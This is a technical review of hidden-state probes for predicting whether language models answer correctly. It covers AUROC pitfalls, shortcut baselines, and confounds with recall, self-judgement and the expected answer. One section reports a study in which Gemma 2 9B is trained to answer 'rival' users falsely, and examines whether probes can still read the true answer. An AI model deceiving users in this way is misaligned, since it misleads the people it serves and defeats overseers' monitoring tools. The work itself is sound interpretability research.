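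Orgad and colleagues also used one answer per question for the AUROCs at the exact answer. Their head could use the answer, but its AUROC of 0.85 on trivia for Mistral does not measure how well it would tell a right answer from a wrong one to the same question. Han and colleagues pooled all the claims regardless of topic. They do not report a comparison of true and false claims about the same person, which would be the nearest equivalent of a within-question test. Some of a head's AUROC could therefore come from detecting which of the 30 people the model has learned a lot about.

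A score can reach a high pooled AUROC without using hidden states. Bulut scored 192,315 answers to mathematics problems by the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, giving each answer the share of the other answers to the same problem that were right. This score had an AUROC of 0.873, though it uses neither the answer's text nor anything inside the model.

### Comparing answers to the same question

Some studies sample several answers to each question and report both figures. In *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, Xi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a linear probe on TriviaQA at the point where a reasoning model has finished thinking and is about to state its answer. They tested it on four sets of factual questions, with ten answers to each of 1,000 questions. The table below shows the results for Qwen3-14B. Its last column scores an answer by how many of the ten samples agree with it.

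| Questions | Probe, pooled | Probe, within question | Answer frequency, within question |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.948 | 0.743 | 0.706 |
| EntityQuestions | 0.913 | 0.700 | 0.683 |
| Natural Questions | 0.826 | 0.587 | 0.610 |
| SimpleQA | 0.705 | 0.561 | 0.512 |

The probe had a pooled AUROC of 0.948, but it was wrong about a quarter of the time when ranking a right and a wrong answer to the same trivia question. Across all four collections, its within-question AUROC was 0.650, compared with 0.637 for answer frequency. On a second model, Ministral-3-8B, the probe did slightly worse than answer frequency (0.637 against 0.669). A small neural network was not consistently better than the linear probe on the pooled figures, so a bigger head is not an obvious remedy.

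The within-question test is also harder because it can only use questions with both right and wrong answers, which are the ones the model is unsure about. For Qwen3-14B on TriviaQA, these were 266 of the 1,000 questions. Xi and colleagues still conclude that the probe mainly detects which questions the model knows, which fits the low accuracy that Servedio and colleagues found on questions of this kind.

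The gap can be even larger on mathematics. Bulut reconstructed an earlier experiment in which a probe predicted whether a reasoning model would solve a problem after it had written only four tokens. The AUROC pooled across problems was 0.849, close to the original result. Bulut then used 256 attempts at each of the 22 problems with enough right and wrong answers, and the AUROC within a problem was 0.496. Attempts can't differ much in four tokens, but the within-problem AUROC stayed at chance up to 512 tokens. A probe trained to compare attempts at the same problem did slightly better, reaching 0.556 after 32 tokens.

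The results of Orgad and colleagues are more encouraging. They used their head to choose the best of 30 sampled answers to each question, which tests how well it separates right from wrong answers to the same question. On trivia, the head's choice was right 71% of the time for instruction-tuned Mistral 7B, compared with 67% for the most common answer. For Llama 3 8B, the figures were 73% and 71%. For the pretrained version of Mistral, the head's choice was right less often (62%) than the most common answer (65%).

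These averages conceal large differences between kinds of question. For instruction-tuned Mistral on trivia, the share of correct choices was:

| How the 30 answers are distributed | Random answer | Most common answer | Head's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly right, some errors | 83% | 99% | 89% |
| A right and a wrong answer about equally common | 45% | 50% | 78% |
| One wrong answer dominates, right one appears | 15% | 0% | 53% |
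| More than ten different answers, right one appears | 19% | 38% | 56% |

One question asked which town in southeast Wales became a World Heritage Site in 2000. The model answered "Caerleon" 29 times and "Blaenavon" once, and the head picked the correct answer, "Blaenavon". Orgad and colleagues take such cases as evidence that a model can encode the right answer while usually giving a wrong one.

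Comparing the head with a random choice among the 30 answers probably makes the third row look better than it is. Copies of the same answer are likely to have similar hidden states, and so similar scores. If a head gave "Caerleon" one arbitrary score and "Blaenavon" another, it would choose "Blaenavon" half the time, while a random draw would choose it only once in 30. The 78% in the second row is stronger evidence. With two main answers, arbitrary scores would give about 50% at best, so this head does detect something about the answers themselves. But when most of the answers are right, a single wrong answer with a high score is enough to make the head choose wrongly, and choosing the most common answer does better by ten percentage points.

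Orgad and colleagues applied their head to the exact answer, whereas Xi and colleagues applied their probe just before it. That may explain part of the difference between their results, but the studies also used different models and measures, so a direct comparison on the same answers is still needed.

Comparing answers to the same question controls for its difficulty, but the answers can still differ in wording. In *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, a probe on the first 48 tokens, before either answer had stated its conclusion, ranked the right answer above the wrong one in 71% of 237 pairs. A classifier using weighted word counts from the same tokens did so in 76%. A within-question AUROC above 0.5 therefore shows that something in the answer predicts correctness, but the signal may be in the text as well as the hidden states.

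## Ruling out shortcuts in the text and the question

A head may score well because of cues that are available without the backbone, such as the question's subject or the answer's length. To check for this, researchers train another predictor on less information, or on a different model's hidden states, and compare its AUROC with the head's. These checks vary greatly in how much they can rule out.

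| Check | What the predictor receives | What a low AUROC excludes |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled labels | The hidden states, with random labels | Mistakes in the test, such as choosing a layer by its test score |
| Input layer | The token's vector before the first layer | The identity of that token as an explanation |
| Length or popularity | One number per question or answer | That number as an explanation |
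| Text encoder | A vector that a separate, usually small model computes from the text | The subject, the type of question and other simple features of the text |
| Another model's hidden states | The same text, processed by a comparable model | Anything that comparable models also encode, including how hard the question is |

### The three weakest checks

Shuffling the labels breaks every link between the inputs and the labels, including any shortcut. A head that relies entirely on a shortcut therefore passes this check.

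The input-layer check rules out almost nothing at the last prompt token, because the chat format makes that token the same for every question. In Qwen2.5's format, it is a line break after the word "assistant", as *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) shows. The input-layer score that Aijaz and colleagues report therefore had to be 0.5. Averaging the input vectors of all the question's tokens would be a better check, because the predictor would then have the question's words, though not their order.

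Testing for length or popularity rules out only that feature, and several weak features can together form a stronger predictor. If ten features were independent and normally distributed, each with an AUROC of 0.60, the best combination would reach 0.79.

A builder can also test whether a head still works when a shortcut feature hardly varies. *Grounding Probes* (2026) sorts responses into ten groups by length and compares only responses in the same group. Length alone had an AUROC of 0.664, but the head's AUROC fell only from 0.894 to 0.881 within these groups, so length accounts for little of its ranking. Other heads may depend on length much more. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) found that answer length alone could match complex hallucination detectors.

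### A separate text encoder

A text encoder turns a text into a vector that reflects its meaning. *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts* (Seo, Lee and Yeo, 2025) describes a small neural network trained on vectors from an encoder with 22.7 million weights, far too few to store many facts. The network predicted which questions Llama 3 8B would answer correctly. It took no input from Llama, yet its AUROC was between 0.667 and 0.826 on six datasets.

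The question alone can help a head predict whether the model's answer will be labeled correct. A model may be good at science and bad at history, so the subject predicts success. A question with two options is easier to guess than an open one. Faulty reference answers can also make the label predictable. If the only accepted answer for Daniel Bernoulli's field is "physics", a model that correctly says "mathematics" is marked wrong, and a head can learn that questions of this kind tend to have the label "wrong".

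In some datasets, the label doesn't depend on the model. SelfAware, a dataset built to test whether models know what they know, contrasts answerable questions with unanswerable ones such as "Do you like to go to the mountains?" The second kind is unanswerable for every model, whatever it knows, so a head that separates the two kinds is only classifying questions.

Seo and colleagues then made the shortcuts harder to use. They tested on subjects missing from the training data and, for Mintaka, also removed questions with two options. The table compares the encoder with a neural network trained on Llama's own hidden states.

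| Questions | Version | Text encoder | Llama's hidden states |
|---|---|---|---|
| ParaRel (short facts) | Original | 0.826 | 0.888 |
| ParaRel | New subjects | 0.576 | 0.703 |
| Mintaka (short facts) | Original | 0.667 | 0.771 |
| Mintaka | New subjects, no two-option questions | 0.616 | 0.728 |
| Explain (long answers) | Original | 0.694 | 0.847 |
| Explain | New subjects | 0.619 | 0.686 |

The AUROC of 0.888 on ParaRel is weaker evidence than it seems that Llama's hidden states reflect its knowledge. The encoder scored nearly as high without Llama, and both scores dropped sharply on new subjects.

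Seo and colleagues subtract the encoder's AUROC from the head's and treat the difference as the model's awareness of its own knowledge. On ParaRel this difference grew from 0.06 to 0.13 on new subjects, and they conclude that the head used more information about the model once the shortcuts were weaker. But AUROCs are not additive, because each further point is harder to gain near 1. Suppose the head combined two independent, normally distributed scores, one with the encoder's AUROC and one specific to the model. To produce the head's results, the model-specific score would need an AUROC of 0.78 on the original questions and 0.69 on new subjects, so it would have become weaker. A clear lead over the encoder is evidence that the hidden states contribute something, but the size of the lead is a poor measure of how much they contribute.

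A small encoder can also miss information in the question that a stronger one would use. If it had never learned who is famous, it could not tell a question about Einstein from one about an obscure physicist, but a model about as large as the backbone could. The commercial embedding that beat the trivia probes of Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues is an example of a stronger encoder.

### Another model's hidden states

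Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, tested whether a model's hidden states predict its own success better than another model's hidden states do. They had Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B answer questions from three factual datasets (Mintaka, TriviaQA and HotpotQA) and two mathematical ones (MATH and GSM1K). They then trained probes to predict whether each model would answer correctly. For each model, one linear probe used its own hidden states at the last token of the question, and others used the other two models' hidden states for the same question. A further probe used Qwen3-Embedding-8B, a text encoder of about the same size. They probed every fifth layer and averaged the AUROC over layers.

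On the full test sets, a model's own hidden states generally predicted its success no better than the best outside probe. On factual questions, the AUROC from the model's own hidden states minus that of the best outside probe was between −0.012 and +0.002 for Llama and Qwen, and between 0.017 and 0.021 for Gemma. But Gemma's hidden states were usually also the best outside source for predicting the success of Llama and Qwen, so they may simply represent questions better. In mathematics, no model's own hidden states had an advantage.

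The hidden states may still contain information specific to the model. Depending on the dataset, two models were both right or both wrong on 72% to 83% of the questions. Suppose Gemma's hidden states showed perfectly whether Gemma would succeed, and nothing else. If Llama's results matched Gemma's on 80% of the questions, a head trained on Gemma's hidden states would predict Llama's success with 80% accuracy, without any information about Llama. Information found only in Llama's hidden states might then add too little accuracy to show up in the comparison.

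### Questions on which two models disagree

Ashuach and colleagues therefore tested the probes only on questions that one model in a pair got right and the other got wrong. Of 10,000 TriviaQA questions, between 1,588 and 2,320 met this condition for each pair.

The probes kept the weights they had learned from all the training questions, and only the test set changed. Retraining them on this subset would have created a new shortcut, because within it Llama is right exactly when Gemma is wrong. A probe on Gemma's hidden states could learn to detect Gemma's success and then predict Llama's by reversing the score, without any information about Llama.

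The table shows the AUROC of a model's own probe minus that of the best outside probe on these questions.

| Model | Mintaka | TriviaQA | HotpotQA | MATH | GSM1K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | +0.023 | +0.034 | +0.025 | −0.010 | −0.035 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | +0.032 | +0.018 | +0.020 | −0.011 | +0.012 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | +0.016 | +0.015 | +0.015 | −0.004 | −0.060 |

All nine differences on factual questions are positive and statistically significant. Ashuach and colleagues describe the advantage as about 5%, meaning that the model's own probe closes about 5% of the gap between the best outside probe's AUROC and a perfect score. This figure ranges from 3.2% to 6.8%. The gain in AUROC itself is smaller. For Gemma on TriviaQA, AUROC rose from about 0.50 with the best outside probe to 0.53 with the model's own.

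The absolute scores are also low. The published differences and percentages imply that a model's own probe had an AUROC of only about 0.50 to 0.57 on these questions, compared with 0.74 to 0.80 on the full factual test sets. So most of what such a probe detects is information that other models share. Averaging over layers hides some of the signal, because the advantage was near zero in early layers and did not become reliable until about layer 10 to 15. At the best layer, the advantage reached 0.081 for Gemma on TriviaQA, but the AUROC was still below 0.6.

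Llama's own probe could beat a probe on Gemma's hidden states in this test even if Llama's hidden states contained nothing specific to Llama. The Gemma probe has learned that Llama can usually answer the questions Gemma can, which is never true of the disagreement questions and could make its predictions worse there. But the models' own probes also beat the embedding model's probe, which has no such signal because the embedding model answers no questions. Ashuach and colleagues consider another objection, that the disagreement questions are harder, and reply that this should hurt all the probes equally.

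The mathematical result is firmer for MATH, where more than 2,500 questions remained for each pair, than for GSM1K, where only 142 to 216 did. On MATH, the model's own hidden states were never better. Ashuach and colleagues suggest that the difficulty of a math problem depends on its structure, which any capable model can represent, whereas recall of a fact depends on what the particular model has stored. The probes used only the question, so a head applied partway through a solution might still detect something specific to the model.

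They also replaced each question with a sentence listing only its names and nouns. Probes on the model's hidden states for these sentences kept 54% to 75% of their above-chance AUROC on the factual datasets and 76% on MATH, but fell to chance on GSM1K. So predicting whether the model will answer a factual question correctly depends heavily on which people and things the question mentions. This isn't necessarily a shortcut, because the hidden states may reflect how familiar this model is with those names. Only a comparison with other models can distinguish this familiarity from the names' general fame.

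Aijaz and colleagues did not apply the two strongest checks to their knowledge probes, and their data suggest that what one model knows would predict what another knows well. In Arabic, Gemma-4-12B knows 6.5% of the facts and Gemma-4-31B knows 12.9%. Both know 40% of the facts that at least one of them knows, so the larger model knows about 85% of what the smaller one knows and 8% of the rest. Scoring each fact by whether Gemma-4-31B knows it would separate the facts Gemma-4-12B knows from all the others with an AUROC of about 0.89. Gemma-4-12B's own probe reached 0.923, on a somewhat easier comparison that left out weak facts. Models from different families share less knowledge, with an overlap as low as 16%, so the probe's lead over an unrelated model could be larger.

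### What the visible answer reveals

A head that grades a written answer may also get its score from the answer's text. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* examines models that write conclusions from a list of premises. It compares probes on the hidden states with a predictor that uses ten features of the visible answer, such as its length, format and completeness. When two language-model judges supplied the labels, the ten features beat the hidden states of a four-billion-parameter model, with an AUROC of 0.947 against 0.818 for a strict standard of correctness and 0.970 against 0.837 for a lenient one. Adding the hidden states to the ten features did not help.

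The explanation is that these models mostly failed by writing fragments or half-finished conclusions, which is visible in the text. A larger model that writes complete, fluent and wrong conclusions would leave fewer such signs. The hidden states may also contain more information than the probes needed, but this experiment cannot show that because the text alone is enough to detect the failures.

Before the model began its answer, four measures of difficulty, including the number of premises and the prompt length, predicted its success on new data better than every hidden-state probe. A head at the last prompt token should therefore be compared with a baseline that uses properties of the question, as should a head at the end of the answer with one that uses properties of the answer.

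A crude grader can also make a probe appear to detect correctness, as *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* points out. If grading by keyword overlap favours longer answers, a probe can predict the label from the answer length encoded in the hidden states, even if those states contain nothing about correctness. Testing on new data does not expose the problem if the same grader labels that data. *The Illusion of Progress* similarly concludes that grading by word overlap made hallucination detectors look better than they were in question answering.

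*PARALLAX* found a more basic flaw in four of six popular benchmarks, which put both the correct and the hallucinated answer into the prompt. On one of them, HaluEval, a measure of word similarity between answer texts reached an AUROC of 0.98 without access to a model. Across the four benchmarks, this measure explained 81% of the variation in the detectors' AUROCs. *PARALLAX* proposes treating a detector's result as suspect if its AUROC is within 0.05 of the text measure's.

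The text measure was at chance on both collections of freely written answers, HaluBench and RAGTruth. Most established detectors were also near chance, but two trained probes on upper-layer hidden states reached about 0.91 on HaluBench. On RAGTruth, every detector scored between 0.43 and 0.57. The HaluBench result is some evidence that probes on free text detect more than its surface. It isn't decisive, because the text measure is a single similarity score, and the probes could still be using length, format or completeness, which scored well on the written conclusions.

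### Four balanced classes

Bhandari and colleagues tried to remove answer-only shortcuts from the training data instead of measuring them afterwards. They appended "True" or "False" to each of a model's answers to TriviaQA questions, and the head had to predict whether the appended word was appropriate.

| Answer | Appended word | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Right | True | Appropriate |
| Right | False | Inappropriate |
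| Wrong | True | Inappropriate |
| Wrong | False | Appropriate |

The four classes are equally common. Even if right answers tend to be short, a head that scores only length has an AUROC of 0.5. It gives each answer the same score whether "True" or "False" follows it, and one of these copies is labeled "appropriate" and the other "inappropriate". The same holds for any score that depends only on the question and answer, including their style and difficulty. The appended word alone also gives 0.5, since half of each word's uses are appropriate. To do better, a head has to use the word and the answer together.

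Bhandari and colleagues trained small neural networks this way on three models with two or three billion weights, then applied them without retraining to questions from HaluEval and PopQA. They left out HaluEval's passages, so the models had to answer from memory. For comparison, they trained ordinary binary heads to predict correctness from the hidden state at the end of the answer, without appending a word.

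| Model | Questions | Four-class head | Binary head |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | TriviaQA | 0.76 | 0.77 |
| | HaluEval | 0.74 | 0.65 |
| | PopQA | 0.65 | 0.54 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | TriviaQA | 0.69 | 0.75 |
| | HaluEval | 0.71 | 0.69 |
| | PopQA | 0.68 | 0.64 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | TriviaQA | 0.73 | 0.62 |
| | HaluEval | 0.68 | 0.61 |
| | PopQA | 0.57 | 0.59 |

The four-class heads transferred better than the binary heads in five of six cases. On Gemma and Llama, the binary heads did better on TriviaQA but worse on the other datasets, as expected if they had learned shortcuts that work only on TriviaQA. Qwen does not follow this pattern, because its binary head was already much worse on TriviaQA.

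The two kinds of head also use hidden states from different token positions, which could explain the result without any shortcuts. The binary head uses the hidden state at the end of the answer, while the four-class head uses the one at the appended word. By then the model has processed a claim that the answer is true or false, which may lead it to evaluate the answer. Separating the two explanations would require training a binary head at the appended word, which Bhandari and colleagues name as a next step.

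In two of the six transfer comparisons, the two heads were also tested on very different numbers of answers (856 and 2,572 for Gemma on HaluEval, and 710 and 2,883 for Llama on PopQA). In the other four, where the numbers are equal or close, the four-class head scored higher in three, by 0.02, 0.07 and 0.11, and lower in one, by 0.01. With the difference in token position as well, the results are only moderate evidence that balancing the classes improves transfer.

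The balanced classes also affect the comparison between linear and non-linear heads. The neural networks outperformed the linear probes on TriviaQA and in five of the six transfer tests. The exception was Qwen on PopQA, where the difference of means scored 0.67 and the network 0.57. On the same dataset, Gemma's network scored 0.65 and LDA 0.56, while the other two linear methods did no better than chance.

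Bhandari and colleagues also retrained the network that reads Gemma's hidden states, using only the 64 directions along which the training hidden states were largest. It kept 85% of its above-chance AUROC on TriviaQA and 95% on HaluEval, but only 56% on PopQA. With 16 directions, it kept over 70% on TriviaQA and HaluEval but fell to chance on PopQA. Much of the information that helps with obscure subjects is therefore spread over many smaller directions, and a test on familiar trivia would not show that it was missing.

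A non-linear head can still use the shortcut. Suppose 70% of short answers are right and 70% of long ones are wrong. A head can then be right 70% of the time using only length and the appended word, if it predicts "appropriate" for a short answer followed by "True" or a long one followed by "False", and "inappropriate" otherwise. Bhandari and colleagues acknowledge that their networks may be doing something like this. A linear head cannot combine two separate features in this way, so it can beat chance only if the backbone has already combined the word with something about the answer. Their linear (LDA) probes reached 0.56 to 0.70 on the new datasets. These scores are a safer estimate of how much of this combination the backbone itself had computed than the networks' scores are.

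## Separating truth from recall, self-belief and the expected answer

A head that does better than surface cues and other models' hidden states is probably using something specific to its own backbone. That could be truth, but it could also be whether the model is recalling something about the subject, whether the model would affirm the answer, or which answer the prompt calls for. These last three usually accompany correct answers, so a head trained on correctness labels can learn any of them and still get a high AUROC.

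If two properties agree on every training example, the data cannot show which one the head has learned. Their labels are the same list of zeros and ones, so training on either produces the same weights. Neither collecting more examples of the same kind nor testing on held-out ones solves this identification problem, because the two properties agree on those examples too.

Two properties often agree on most but not all examples. Suppose a model answers 100 questions, and a researcher then asks it whether each answer is correct. An answer is endorsed if the model replies yes and rejected if it replies no.

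| | Endorsed | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 45 | 5 |
| Incorrect | 5 | 45 |

A head that scores every endorsed answer 1 and every rejected answer 0 measures only the model's own judgement. Pairing each of the 50 correct answers with each of the 50 incorrect ones gives 2,500 pairs. The head ranks 2,025 of them correctly, ties on 450 and ranks 25 incorrectly, so its AUROC for correctness is 0.90. On the ten answers where correctness and judgement disagree, its AUROC is 0. Only those ten answers can show whether the head measures correctness or judgement, but they have little effect on the overall AUROC.

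### Errors that look like recall

Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* that hidden states mainly reflect whether the model is recalling something about the subject, not whether the answer is true. They distinguish wrong answers that come from real associations from those that don't. For example, a model that has often seen Barack Obama's name near "Chicago" may name Chicago as his birthplace, while a model that has learned nothing about a Brenda Johnston may still complete a sentence about her birthplace with "Portland".

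They tested this on the pretrained versions of Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, using 12,293 prompts that asked for a person's father, mother, spouse or date of birth. To classify a wrong answer, they blocked the model's attention to the person's name and measured how much the output probabilities changed. If the change was larger than the average for correct answers, they counted the error as associated with the person, and otherwise as unassociated. Llama gave 3,506 correct answers, 1,406 associated errors and 7,381 unassociated ones.

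They then trained separate probes to tell each kind of error from correct answers. The table shows the probes' AUROCs for Llama, along with those of two simple predictors.

| Predictor | Associated errors | Unassociated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden state at the last token | 0.69 | 0.93 |
| Hidden state at the person's name | 0.65 | 0.91 |
| Attention to the name | 0.58 | 0.92 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.49 | 0.86 |
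| Popularity of the person | 0.48 | 0.87 |

Unassociated errors are easy to detect partly because they tend to concern obscure people. Wikipedia page views, a measure of popularity, separated them from correct answers fairly well without any access to the model. Page views could not separate associated errors from correct answers, because both tend to concern well-known people. Associated errors made up about 1% of Llama's errors on the least viewed people and 29% on the most viewed. Such a head is therefore least reliable on popular subjects, which users probably ask about most.

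An overall AUROC hides this weakness. Since 84% of Llama's errors were unassociated, a head with an AUROC of 0.93 on those errors and 0.69 on the rest would score 0.89 overall.

The sorting method accounts for some of the contrast. An error counts as associated only if it depends on the name more than the average correct answer does, so associated errors have to resemble correct answers in that respect. Cheang and colleagues acknowledge this for attention, but it also applies to the last token, which receives its information about the person through attention. The hidden state at the name is better evidence, because blocking later tokens' attention to the name doesn't change it, and the gap there was about as large. Even so, 0.69 is well above chance, so the hidden states contain some information that separates recalled truths from recalled falsehoods, but much less than separates recall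 from guessing.

Training the model itself did not remove the difficulty. Cheang and colleagues added small trainable adapters throughout Llama and taught it to refuse 1,000 questions that it had answered wrongly. The model then refused 82% of new questions of the same kind when the errors were unassociated, but only 33% when they were associated.

These results come from pretrained models, but strong, misleading associations might also explain why Orgad and colleagues found consistent errors hardest to detect in instruction-tuned models.

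### Wrong answers that the model endorses

*Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding* (Lu, 2026) tested whether correctness probes follow the facts or the model's own judgement. The experiment used four instruction-tuned models, 5,549 maths problems and 17,856 questions about which actor played a character in a film. Each model answered every question eight times. When a model gave both right and wrong answers to a question, Lu picked one of each and asked the model whether it believed each was correct. Lu kept a pair only if the model gave a probability of at least 70% to either yes or no for both answers. The hidden states came from the last token of the answer, before the model was asked about its belief.

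The models often misjudged these answers. Llama 3.1 8B rejected 1,853 of its 2,780 correct answers about films, and Qwen2.5 7B endorsed 1,719 of its 2,307 wrong answers in maths. These counts do not show how often models misjudge their answers in ordinary use, because the selection keeps only questions that a model sometimes gets right and sometimes gets wrong.

Lu computed a direction as the difference of means between correct and incorrect answers in one subject, then used it to score answers in the other. If the direction measured correctness, right answers that the model rejected would score higher than wrong answers that it endorsed. The table shows how often the opposite happened.

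| Model | Trained on maths, tested on films | Trained on films, tested on maths |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.722 | 0.653 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.794 | 0.567 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.721 | 0.788 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 0.874 | 0.686 |

All eight figures are above 0.5, so the directions tracked the model's judgement even though they were trained only on correctness labels. Question difficulty can't explain this, because each question was paired with one right and one wrong answer.

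Lu then tried to remove the model's judgement from the direction by taking the difference between right and wrong answers separately among those the model endorsed and those it rejected, then averaging the two differences. The resulting direction's AUROC for correctness on the conflict cases in the other subject was still below chance, at 0.167 to 0.441. A direction built the same way for the model's judgement predicted that judgement with an AUROC of 0.572 to 0.928. On two multiple-choice benchmarks not used in training, the correctness direction again scored below 0.5 in all 16 tests.

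The hidden states may still contain usable information about correctness, as a small example shows. Suppose being correct adds (1, 1) to a two-number hidden state, and being endorsed adds (0, 3).

| Answer | Hidden state | Score with weights (1, 1) | Score with weights (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, endorsed | (1, 4) | 5 | 1 |
| Correct, rejected | (1, 1) | 2 | 1 |
| Wrong, endorsed | (0, 3) | 3 | 0 |
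| Wrong, rejected | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |

Lu's second method recovers the effect of correctness exactly, as (1, 1). That direction still ranks the wrong but endorsed answer above the correct but rejected one, because it overlaps with the much larger effect of endorsement. Weights of (1, 0) would separate correct answers from wrong ones perfectly. A difference of means cannot produce those weights, but logistic regression on all four kinds of answer could. Lu tested only differences of means, so we don't yet know how well a better-fitted probe would do on these models.

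Another of Lu's analyses suggests that there is a signal for such a probe to detect. It used all four kinds of answer and compared answers to the same question. With the model's judgement held constant, correct answers scored about 0.2 to 0.45 standard deviations higher than wrong ones on the transferred correctness direction. Endorsed answers scored about 0.7 to 1.4 standard deviations higher than rejected ones. The direction therefore reflects correctness, but it reflects the model's judgement more strongly.

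Uncertainty overlaps with correctness in a similar way. *Are LLM Uncertainty and Correctness Encoded by the Same Features?* (2026) uses sparse autoencoders, which break hidden states into separate features, and sorts the features by whether they accompany uncertainty, wrong answers or both. Three of the 102 features that accompany both were enough to predict correctness. Using them to decide which questions to decline raised accuracy from 62% to 81%, with 53% of questions still answered. A head built on such features would be useful, but its success would not show that the model represents correctness separately from its own uncertainty.

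### When the expected answer is false

A model may also give a false answer because the situation calls for one. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) studied this with a game. The prompt states a secret bit, such as an access flag set to 1, and a user who claims to be an ally or a rival asks for its value. The model should tell an ally the truth and a rival the opposite. It replies with one of two letters, and the prompt changes what the letters stand for on every trial, so a probe cannot succeed by predicting a particular letter.

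| User | True bit | Expected answer |
|---|---|---|
| Ally | 0 | 0 |
| Ally | 1 | 1 |
| Rival | 0 | 1 |
| Rival | 1 | 0 |

Jayabahu trained Gemma 2 9B by reinforcement learning until it answered every rival falsely, then trained logistic-regression probes to predict the true bit from the hidden state at the last prompt token. At the final layer, probes trained only on conversations with allies averaged an AUROC of 0.006 on conversations with rivals across three training runs. Probes trained on both kinds of conversation reached 1.000 on the same test data.

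A score of 0.006 might suggest that the model had learned to hide the truth. But with allies, the true bit and the expected answer have identical labels, so the same probe could equally be called a probe for the expected answer. To see how it performs under each name, let *s*₁ be its score on a random rival conversation in which the true bit is 1, and *s*₀ its score on one in which the bit is 0. Leaving ties aside,

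AUROC for the true bit = P(*s*₁ > *s*₀)

With rivals, the expected answer is 1 exactly when the true bit is 0, so the positive and negative examples swap places:

AUROC for the expected answer = P(*s*₀ > *s*₁)

One of these two events must happen, so their probabilities sum to one, with a tie counting as half of each. The probe that scored 0.006 for the true bit therefore scored 0.994 for the expected answer. It had learned a feature that predicts the expected answer almost perfectly, and its score doesn't show whether the truth is missing from the hidden state.

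The sum follows from the labels alone, but which of the two properties the probe tracks depends on the model and the layer. Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B did not learn the game from the same training, and they gave rivals one fixed answer whatever the bit was. Probes trained on their conversations with allies scored 0.815 and 0.969 for the true bit in conversations with rivals. In one run, Gemma's ally-trained probe worked well through layer 16 of 42 but ranked the bits in reverse from layer 29 onwards.

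Testing a probe on the kind of conversation it was trained on does not reveal this. In a simpler version of the game, Jayabahu compared two probes on an instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B. One was trained with the test's system prompt wording, and the other with different wording. Both were perfectly accurate on new conversations with allies. On the same conversations with rivals, the first had an AUROC of 0.080 and the second 0.986.

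The success of the mixed training shows that the final hidden state contains the true bit in a form a linear probe can use. A linear probe could not compute the true bit from the expected answer and the user's role alone. In the table, the true bit equals the expected answer for allies and its opposite for rivals, and no weighted sum of the two can produce that pattern.

The mixed probes had about 700 training examples and the ally-trained ones about 350, and only the mixed training included labelled conversations with rivals. Jayabahu did not compare the probes using equal amounts of training data, so it is unclear how much of the improvement comes from separating the two properties. The prompt also states the bit, so the probe may be detecting a copy of the prompt's text instead of anything the model worked out.

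To address the second problem, Jayabahu made the model infer the bit, for example by comparing the lengths of two queues under a stated rule. On an instructed Gemma 2 9B, the mixed probe stayed at chance through layer 16 and then rose to 1.000. A stated bit was readable by layer 4, so the delay is evidence against simple copying. But none of the models tested on inferred bits had learned to deceive rivals reliably, and in one run Gemma answered rivals falsely only 54.5% of the time. A probe trained on stated bits also scored as low as 0.282 on inferred ones in the reward-trained Gemma, so its direction did not represent truth in general.

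### Unknown is not false

A head trained only on true and false statements cannot represent that the model lacks the information. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad, 2025) therefore uses three classes. A statement is true for a model if what the model has learned supports it, false if what the model has learned supports its negation, and neither if what the model has learned supports neither. A low score from a true-false head could mean that the statement is false for the model and needs correcting, or that the model lacks the information and someone needs to look it up.

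Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad used invented names in the third kind of statement, such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate". A program generated the names by imitating the letter patterns of real ones. The true and false statements concern real cities, medicines and words. All three classes include negated statements, so the word "not" does not reveal the label.

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad's method, sAwMIL (sparse aware multiple-instance learning), uses the hidden states of all the tokens in a statement. A first linear fit scores every token. The method then keeps high-scoring tokens as positive examples only if they belong to the part that completes the claim, such as the name of the country. A second fit uses these examples to train the final linear probe. They train one probe for each class against the other two and convert the three scores into probabilities. The combined probe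 abstains when a statement looks too unlike the labelled examples set aside for calibration.

The researchers tested sAwMIL on 16 models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, nine of them tuned for chat or instructions. For comparison, they adapted a difference-of-means probe to label unusual statements as neither true nor false. On word definitions, using the chat version of Qwen2.5 14B, this probe identified only 7% of the statements that were neither, while sAwMIL identified almost all of them. When the researchers asked the model to classify the statements, it labelled about a third of those that were neither as false.

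Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad also tested each sAwMIL probe on the two datasets it had not been trained on. The Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect classification, averaged 0.772 for chat models and 0.682 for pretrained ones. However, the chat version of Gemma 7B did much worse than its pretrained version. They report results from the best layer for each model and dataset, so both averages are probably slightly too high.

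They also moved hidden states along the learned directions to see whether the model's output changed. A trial succeeded if opposite movements had opposite effects on the probability of the correct word, and if those effects matched the ones for most other statements. Excluding cases that failed completely, the average success rate was 80.1% for chat models and 70.9% for pretrained models. In both versions of Gemma 2 9B and the chat version of Qwen2.5 14B, opposite movements could both raise the probability or both lower it. A linear probe can therefore classify statements well without finding a direction that controls the answer.

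The identification problem also arises here, because every "neither" statement contains an invented name and no true or false statement does. The probe may be detecting strange names rather than the model's lack of knowledge. This would fit with the "neither" probe often working well in early layers and sometimes responding to "Staakess" before the sentence had made any claim. However, for Llama 3 8B, statements about moniliasis, a real medical condition, landed close to the "neither" group, which suggests that the probe also responds to real but unfamiliar terms.

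Two additions to the data would help separate the explanations. Researchers could include real people and places that the model usually gets wrong, identified by sampling its answers repeatedly. They could also state a fact about an invented city earlier in the prompt and then test a statement that repeats it. A probe that detects missing knowledge should respond to the first kind of example but not the second.

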